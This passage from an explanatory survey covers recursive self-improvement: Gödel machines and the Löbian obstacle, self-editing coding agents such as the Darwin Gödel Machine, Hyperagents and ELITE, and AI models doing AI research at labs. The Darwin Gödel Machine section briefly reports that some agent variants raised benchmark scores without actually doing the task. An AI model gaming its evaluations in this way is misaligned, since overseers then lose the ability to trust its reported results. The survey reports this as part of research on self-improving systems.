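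The theorem compares switching programs only with continuing the current search, given the machine's axioms and remaining time. A far better program may exist that the search would never find. A machine that never proves a target theorem keeps its original program. The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict one another. Consistent axioms can still be false, and if they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof could favour a harmful rewrite.

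The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine's ability will grow. In the lever example, the best program may have no proof searcher, because further searching would only waste time. *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, explicitly extends the optimality claim to rewrites that destroy the searcher. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber describes the design as formalising, "in a certain sense", Good's remarks on an intelligence explosion. The design does formalise a machine that redesigns itself, but Good's explosion also depends on how often improvements come and how large they are, and the theorem sets no lower limit on either.

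### Why nobody has built a complete one

The first difficulty is the cost of the search. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tests short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. In a language with K instructions, a program of length l gets a share of about K^(−l). If that program needs f steps to write the proof, the search takes on the order of

f · K^l

steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal up to a constant factor, because K^l does not depend on how hard the theorem is. The constant can be enormous, however. With 10 possible instructions and a program 20 instructions long, it is 10²⁰. A proof that takes 1,000 steps to write would then take about 10²³ steps to find, or around three million years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

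A first useful rewrite might make the machine's searcher much faster, but the machine has to find that rewrite at the original speed. Schmidhuber leaves open which ready-made theorems programmers should supply to shorten this initial search. The design also works with other searchers, so a stronger theorem prover could greatly shorten the search, though it would not remove the other difficulties.

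A Gödel machine needs a correct formal model of the world. Schmidhuber argues that any assumption about the environment can be written as an axiom, because otherwise scientists could not write papers about it. Writing the axioms is easy for Go, because the rules are exact. For a robot in a house, axioms that allow for almost any environment are likely to be true, but they support few proofs that a rewrite will help. Narrower axioms support more proofs but are more likely to be wrong.

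Some real improvements also have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and a target theorem could be one of them. The machine must skip such a rewrite, as well as any whose proof is too long to find in time. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much in these cases either.

People often adopt improvements without proof, as DeepMind did when it chose between AlphaGo Zero's networks by test matches. A Gödel machine could make some use of such evidence. One of its instructions turns the observed contents of memory into a theorem, so the machine could run a test and cite the result in a proof about expected reward. But it would still need axioms that connect success in the test with later reward.

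*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an attempt to build a Gödel machine. Steunebrink belonged to Schmidhuber's research group, and MIRI was consulting on the work. He had largely solved the mechanical side of self-rewriting with Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own instructions and variables. On a desktop computer, Sleight offered about 50 million opportunities a second to interrupt a process and examine it.

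The reasoning was still missing. Steunebrink was working on a formal description of how the system runs its code, written inside a program that the system would run. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers could reason about code that contains the prover and keeps running during the reasoning. Steunebrink was not optimistic that someone could program such a machine, start it and wait for great intelligence to emerge. The interview also mentions Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle.

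### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty that arises when a program that acts on proofs evaluates whether to install a successor that also acts on proofs. More computing power would not solve this difficulty.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse a simplified version of such a program. It has a default action, and it takes a different action only if it has a proof that the alternative has at least as much expected utility. The proof must be in a formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Now suppose the proposed action is to install a successor that works in the same way but uses a theory T′. The natural argument for installing it is:

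1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its own default action or take one that it has proved, in T′, to be at least as good.
2. Whatever T′ proves is true.
3. The successor's action will therefore be at least as good as its default.
4. The successor's default is at least as good as the current program's default, so installing the successor does no harm.

The program has to prove each step in T, but it cannot prove step 2 if T′ is the same theory as T. In that case, step 2 requires T to prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every relevant statement φ. Löb's theorem (1955) states that T can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ.

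The theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. But T proves φ exactly when adding "φ is false" leads to a contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent, so T already proves φ.

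Here the relevant statements have the form "action a is at least as good as the successor's default". If T could prove step 2 for every such statement, it could also prove the statements themselves, including those about disastrous actions. The successor's default would then have to be the worst action available.

The current program can check any proof it already has, but it cannot guarantee in advance that its successor's proofs will lead to true conclusions. This matters because a better searcher is useful largely for finding new proofs. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. But a faster searcher will find proofs that the old one would never have reached in its lifetime, and the machine will act on them. The natural argument that these extra rewrites do no harm again needs step 2.

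Fallenstein and Soares find a further problem with the Gödel machine. Its default is to remain a Gödel machine, and to prove that switching to another program is strictly better, it needs an upper limit on what it could achieve by not switching. If its theory were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and a proof of a false statement might happen to lead it to adopt the best possible program. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove that its theory is consistent. They conclude that it could never prove any action strictly better than the default.

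The lever example suggests that this conclusion is too broad. Even the best later program could not recover the reward lost while the machine waited, so the machine can put an upper limit on the reward from waiting without proving its theory consistent. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also still holds, since it covers only rewrites the machine has found a proof for. But many useful rewrites may have no such proof, or only one that avoids the natural argument.

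### Ways round the obstacle and their costs

The simplest response is to add step 2 to T as an axiom. If T and T′ are the same, this makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also give an informal example of the harm it would do. A program's goal is to have a button pressed, no matter when or by whom. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing, the next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

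This is the procrastination paradox. With ZFC alone, the reasoning fails at step 2 and the program presses the button. The obstacle therefore blocks some bad decisions as well as good ones, and a satisfactory solution must allow only the good ones.

One partial solution uses a series of theories. T₀ is ZFC, and each later theory adds the axiom that everything the previous theory proves is true. A program that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. But each successor uses a weaker theory than its predecessor, so after seven rewrites the program uses T₀ and the series has no weaker theory left.

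Fallenstein later found a series of theories that runs the other way. Each theory can prove that certain conclusions of the next one are true, so a program can justify any number of rewrites. This works only for statements that a checkable condition holds at every time, such as the AI not having destroyed the world by then. To put utility into this form, Fallenstein and Soares give later rewards less weight, so that the total stays finite. A program can then compare two plans through a series of finite calculations that assign the unknown future of the better plan its highest possible value. The utilities must be computable.

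It also requires an environment about which the program can prove certain basic facts. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that causal graphs with a particular structure meet this condition. "Tiling" usually refers to an agent constructing successors like itself, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the central problem as how the first agent can trust that the later ones will keep similar goals. Fallenstein and Soares could not extend their result to the Gödel machine.

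Christiano and colleagues proposed a system in 2013 that replaces proofs with probabilities, but according to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox affects it in almost the same form. Programmers could also vouch for the proof checker themselves and prevent the machine from changing it. The machine would then not have to justify a new checker, but it would still have to predict which rewrites the old one would accept, and it could no longer rewrite all of its own code. The most practical response so far has been to give up proof and judge changes by test results, as the coding agents do in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues.

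### How much of the machine stays fixed

In a 2008 reply to a reader, Yudkowsky described the Gödel machine as a genuine recursion, because changes can reach the level that controls the program's own thinking. He also thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to realise, and the Löbian obstacle has since supported that view. He added that some of Schmidhuber's suggestions might hamper the system with a "protected level", but did not say which ones.

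Schmidhuber's text supports this last criticism only in part. It describes the machine as able to modify all of its software. A rewrite can change the problem solver, the searcher, the test for target theorems, the axioms and even the utility function, provided that the change is useful according to the current utility function. The machine could also spend 10 years of a 100-year life building itself faster hardware. A rewrite cannot directly overwrite the computer's clock or the memory that holds inputs from the environment. These exceptions limit the machine very little, and they stop it from writing itself a record of high rewards.

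One optional feature fits Yudkowsky's description better. After each success, the searcher can freeze the program that found the proof, so later proof-writing programs can read and copy it but not alter it. But a full rewrite could remove this rule along with the rest of the searcher.

The initial standard of proof is a more serious restriction. The machine may adopt a looser standard later, but it must first prove, under the original standard and axioms, that doing so is useful. People write those axioms and the first utility function, so their mistakes can affect every later version. Chen and colleagues rank formal proof among the strongest evaluators, but it guarantees a good result only if the axioms are true. Because the machine makes all its changes itself, it is a case of what Yampolskiy calls direct self-improvement.

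One improvement could help the machine find the next in two ways. A rewrite can speed up the searcher, if the machine can justify it. The searcher can also spend half its time on programs that begin with the one behind its latest success, which would help a great deal if the next proof were similar and slow the search only a little if it were not. Nobody has compared a complete machine with a frozen copy of itself, so the size of either effect is unknown. The descending series of theories also suggests that each version might search faster than the last but be able to justify fewer further rewrites.

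## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: coding agents that edit their own code

In recent self-rewriting programs, a language model suggests the changes, and tests usually replace the Gödel machine's proofs. Most are coding agents, which are language models with scaffolds that let them run commands and read and edit files. Those files can include the scaffold's own code.

### STOP: an improver that works on its own code

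Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program called an improver:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The improver I takes a scoring function u, an existing solution s and a language model L. It prompts the model for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score. Because s can be any program, the improver can also work on its own code. This requires a way to score improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the solutions an improver produces on a set of tasks.

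The main task was to predict labels for strings of bits after seeing examples, some with wrong labels. The average score on new examples rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. An improver that GPT-4 had rewritten over four rounds also beat the original on five other tasks. The score rose from 21 to 75 per cent on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on an assignment problem.

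The same loop can therefore help or harm, depending on the model's weights. Because STOP cannot change those weights, Zelikman and colleagues do not call it full recursive self-improvement. They also point out that getting better at other tasks does not necessarily make an improver better at improving itself.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-editing to a complete coding agent. Its system, the DGM, began with a deliberately simple agent that had a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file at a time.

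The DGM keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the benchmark's hidden tests. Following a fixed prompt, o1 proposes one general improvement and words it as a request to a software engineer.
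3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks. Children that do well enough go on to 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest then face another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is random, but some agents have a better chance than others. Each agent has a weight w:

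w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. A solves 50 per cent of tasks and has four working children, B solves 40 per cent and has none, and C solves 20 per cent and has none. Their weights are about 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the system picks B about 65 per cent of the time, A 24 per cent and C 11 per cent. B is more likely to be picked than the higher-scoring A because it has no working children yet. The system keeps C eligible because a change that lowers the score now may make a higher score possible later.

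### What 80 rounds of self-editing achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python projects, and solving one may require changes to several files. Polyglot covers six programming languages, and most of its tasks require code in a single file.

On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks, up from 20 per cent for the starting agent. The best openly available agent that people had designed around the same model solved 51 per cent of the same tasks. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of tasks, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so choosing the best of many agents on a small sample probably exaggerated the gain.

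The changes were ordinary software engineering. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a particular piece of text. One agent added a check that made it try again, up to three times, if its solution was empty or changed only test files. Others generated several solutions and used a model to pick the best. Some variants raised their scores without doing the task.

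Many of the improvements also helped when the agents ran on other models, though not equally. The starting agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 23 and 33 per cent respectively. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini for the tests, improved on the starting agent by only about one percentage point with either Claude model.

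Transfer between benchmarks was similarly uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting score, whereas the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, up from 20. Programming language made less difference, as an agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in the other five languages as one evolved on all six.

A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

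### What the self-editing and the archive each contributed

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the percentage of tasks the best agent solved. The Polyglot scores are from the smaller sample.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
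| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

In the third version, children still inherited their parents' improved code, but the starting agent did all the editing. This is close to the frozen-copy comparison that Dong and colleagues ask for. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points with the frozen editor, compared with 30 for the full system. A search guided by tests, with a capable language model proposing the changes, was therefore enough to produce most of the gain without the agents becoming better editors.

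The other 11 points suggest that the agents became better at editing code. The share of child agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence of this. It was 51.3 per cent in the full system, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made the edits. The SWE-bench comparison is rough because the full run cost more than twice as much as the run with a frozen editor. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead is unlikely to come from one lucky run.

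Removing the archive lowered performance more. Without it, the system always edited its latest working version, so one bad edit made every later improvement harder. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

However, the agents cannot edit the archive procedure, the benchmark tests, o1's prompt or the weights of the language model. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly counts the agents' code and the stored variants as the part of the DGM that changes, and the language model and test feedback as outside resources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could edit its own search procedure or the script that trains its model, but both would require far more computing.

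### Is a better coder a better self-editor?

Zhang and colleagues take a higher benchmark score as a sign that the agent will also be better at improving itself, because editing its own code, like a benchmark task, requires it to change a set of files to meet a request. The claim that the DGM is recursive depends on this assumption.

A benchmark task comes with a clear description of what is wrong, but to improve itself, an agent must also work out which change would be worth making. In the DGM, o1 largely decides this. It has little evidence for the decision because, as *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out, each edit in such systems draws on one agent's attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine compares several agents before proposing an edit.

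In 2025 Wang and colleagues measured how well benchmark scores predict later improvement. After a run finished, they compared each agent's own score with the best score any of its descendants reached. In the DGM, the correlation between the two was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. In SICA, a similar system that builds on its highest scorer, it was 0.444 on SWE-bench and 0.274 on Polyglot. Even at the highest of these correlations, an agent's own score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

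Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), chooses parents according to how the whole family has done. It calls an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology, and estimates the clade's promise as follows:

promise = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 each, while agent B passes 4 and its two children pass 6 and 7. The HGM would be more likely to build on B, even though A itself scores higher, because B's clade has passed 17 of 30 tests and A's has passed 12.

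This estimate correlated with the descendants' best scores at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. It has an advantage because it uses some descendants' results to predict how others will do. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant. They also calculated each figure from a different system's run, so the comparison is not exact.

The HGM's better predictions reduced computing time more than they improved the final score. Starting from 40 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM reached 56.7 per cent, the DGM 53.3 and SICA 50, although SICA ran into repeated errors less than halfway through. The HGM solved only two more tasks than the DGM, but it used 517 hours of processor time, compared with the DGM's 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the HGM raised its score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent.

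The low correlations show that a benchmark score is a poor guide to which agent to build on. They are weaker evidence about how well an agent edits code. An agent's descendants may do well because it edits well, or because it passes on code that any competent editor could improve. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change the editor while keeping the inherited code the same.

### Hyperagents: making the editing procedure editable

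The assumption fails more clearly outside coding. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not get better at editing its own program as a result. In *Hyperagents*, which first appeared in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues address this by letting the system work on its editing skill directly.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent receives the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left, and its instructions are simply to modify any part of the code. The meta agent replaces the DGM's fixed step in which o1 proposed each change. Hyperagents keep the archive and, in the main experiments, a fixed rule for choosing parents.

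On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as large a gain as the DGM's. The researchers then had the system work on two other tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, and a fixed reinforcement-learning algorithm uses it to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

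The scores below are medians over five runs of 100 rounds each, on test tasks the agents had not seen during the search. On the paper task, a score of 1 would mean that every prediction was correct. The robot score measures how well the trained robot performs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
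| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The paper-review scores overstate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format, while random guesses in that format would be correct half the time. Much of the rise to 0.710 therefore came from learning how to submit an answer. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task. The experiment shows that hyperagents can remove the need for a person to adapt the DGM to each task, but not that they clearly outperform the hand-adapted version.

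Hyperagents nearly always wrote reward functions that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted DGM often wrote ones that only made it stand tall.

### Do learned editing skills carry over to new tasks?

Zhang and colleagues also tested hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs on a task they had not worked on, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce 50 new task agents. They then chose the best of these using separate validation problems and measured how much it improved on the first task agent's test score.

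The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of 0.0, and the experienced ones achieved 0.630. The earlier runs had changed both the task agent and the meta agent, so the researchers also transferred each one alone. An experienced meta agent working on the original task agent achieved 0.620. The original meta agent working on an experienced task agent achieved only 0.100, and the results varied widely between runs.

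This test separates editing skill from inherited code, which the HGM's correlations could not do. It also matches Dong and colleagues' frozen-copy comparison more closely than the DGM's ablation does, because the old and new editors started from the same task agent. The new editor produced much better results in a field where it had no practice. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM did not show this transfer.

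The useful changes seem to have been ways of keeping records. Some hyperagents wrote code that tracked the scores of successive versions and calculated whether they were improving. Others kept notes for later versions. One wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was less accurate but better balanced, and it planned to combine the two. Such notes could help with almost any task.

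The first grading agent had also scored zero because of its output format, and in most runs the original meta agent failed to fix even that in 50 rounds. Part of the difference between its result and the 0.630 may therefore reflect only whether the editor fixed a basic fault.

A longer experiment tested whether the advantage would last. This time the meta agents could keep editing themselves, for 200 rounds. Hyperagents with earlier experience progressed faster, but their final score of 0.640 was not statistically significantly different from the 0.610 reached by those starting from scratch. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

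### Self-improvement without task scores

All of these systems choose what to build on by running agents on tasks, which is slow and expensive. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a coding agent could improve without seeing any task results. In each round, the system, ELITE, examines its own code for weaknesses and proposes seven improvements. It makes each change on a separate copy of the same parent, and simple automatic checks remove any copy that doesn't run properly. The language model then reads the working versions, decides which changes fit together, and writes them into one new agent. That agent replaces the parent if it passes a stricter set of checks.

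The researchers compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in all three. The DGM and HGM used results from 60 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks, to guide their searches. The researchers then tested all three systems on those 60 tasks and on samples from two other benchmarks. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours per run |
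|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 |

ELITE nearly matched the other two on SWE-bench Pro and did better on the other two benchmarks. The DGM gained almost 27 points on the tasks it had used in its search, but the gain disappeared on the other benchmarks, although Zhang and colleagues had reported in 2025 that such gains transferred. This suggests that much of the gain was specific to those 60 tasks. A variant of ELITE that chose among the seven children by testing them on SWE-bench Pro tasks showed a similar pattern, scoring 91.7 per cent on that benchmark but only 70 and 62 per cent on the others, although this was a single run.

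A language model can therefore judge quite well, from reading code, which changes are likely to help. That judgement comes from its weights, so ELITE has moved part of the evaluator into the model rather than removing it. ELITE also still needs the automatic checks, without which the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52 per cent, below the starting agent's 62.7.

After one ten-round run, Ren and colleagues also tested every version it had produced. The first successful update raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60 to 81.7 per cent. Two of the next four updates lowered the score, and together the four added only 5 points, although scores above 80 per cent leave less room for improvement. In the other five rounds, the system failed to produce an acceptable new agent.

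### The five questions applied to self-editing coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents make lasting changes to their scaffolds. A hyperagent can also change the instructions and code it uses to propose later changes. Unlike AlphaGo Zero and AZR, both leave model weights unchanged.

The agents write changes to their own code, using a language model for the reasoning. In the DGM, a second model selects what to change, so the self-improvement is indirect in Yampolskiy's terms. Hyperagents are closer to direct self-improvement because one program both selects and makes its own edits.

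The fixed part includes the weights of the language model, the benchmark tests and, in most experiments, the rules of the search. The weights may matter most. The DGM's starting agent solved 20 per cent of its SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the ELITE experiments, a starting agent with the DGM's scaffold solved 64 per cent of a different sample with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The samples may differ in difficulty, but switching to a newer model, which none of these systems can produce, seems to have helped more than the DGM's 80 rounds of self-editing with the older one.

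For coding, the evaluator is usually a test suite, which is near the strong end of Chen and colleagues' ranking. Paper review and mathematics grading rely on past human decisions, and ELITE relies mainly on a model's reading of its own code. Other designs try to improve the evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², which keeps a self-rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which should make it harder to tailor changes to known tests. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses a reviewer agent that gives feedback before the full Polyglot test and evolves together with the coding agent. Part of the evaluator can then change, but the benchmark stays fixed, so this system, like the others that rely on a benchmark, still fits Chen and colleagues' definition of bounded self-refinement.

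There is good reason to call hyperagents recursive under Dong and colleagues' definition. They can change their own improvement process, and the changed process beat a frozen copy of the original on a new task. The DGM's ablation supports a similar but weaker claim. It is unclear whether ELITE is recursive, because none of the seven variants that Ren and colleagues tested kept the first agent as the editor throughout.

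These comparisons show that a later editor can be better than the first, but not whether editors keep getting better or by how much. To find out, researchers could freeze the meta agent at rounds 25, 50, 75 and 100 of a run, give each version the same new task and the same number of attempts, and see whether the differences between successive versions grow or shrink.

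## AI companies using their models to build the next models

The self-editing coding agents could rewrite their scaffolds but not the weights of the underlying language model. A company that develops language models can change both. It regularly trains new models, and its current models now do much of the work: they write training code, prepare data, run experiments and monitor training for faults. Training produces the weights of a successor, which can then take over the same work.

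### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

Google DeepMind announced an early example, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The original system used language models from Google's Gemini family.

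One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Much of that training consists of multiplying large matrices, which a small program called a kernel does on the chip. The kernel cuts each matrix into tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, so engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, using the kernel's measured running time as the score. Google DeepMind reported that the new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

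The second figure is much smaller because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If that part is f, and the kernel becomes s times as fast, then

share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

With a speedup of s = 1.23, the kernel needs about 19 per cent less time. For that to save 1 per cent of total training time, the kernel must originally have taken up about 5 per cent of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that stay at the same speed limit how much the whole can speed up.

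Reducing the computing time needed to train Gemini doesn't make it more capable. The reduction improves AlphaEvolve only if Google uses the saved time to train a better model and then uses that model in AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said this feedback takes months.

People also have to set up each search. The user writes a description of the problem and a simple starting program, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics. Those experts spent many months learning which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

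### What Anthropic measured

By 2026 models were working on far more than single kernels. In June, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

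A March 2026 poll of 130 research staff gave a lower figure. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report as weak evidence, partly because its sample was small and partly because earlier METR research had found that people struggle to judge such gains accurately.

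Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how producing eight times as much code affects research. Kwa finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under all the standard economic models. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. One difficulty is that people choose to have different code written when it takes less effort to produce. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had evidently not considered them worth four years of an engineer's time.

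Anthropic asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run would speed up far less, but the comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code.

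Research also involves deciding what to try. In one project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

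A test of smaller decisions gave a more mixed result. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, acting as judge and able to see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

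In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. Six months of growth is a short record to extrapolate that far, especially if the work that was easiest to hand over went first.

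### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents were doing more of every kind of research activity than in January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what they wrote. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown greatly.

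Over the previous six months, agents successfully completed tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, but a person had to step in at least once on more than half of them.

OpenAI returned to the subject in November with a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human intervention:

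| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The table understates the agents' progress if researchers now hand over harder work of the same length, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers find the agents very useful.

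### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company could write more code and run more experiments without improving its models any faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside attempt to measure the improvement itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

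METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's, which does not cover work without a clear specification.

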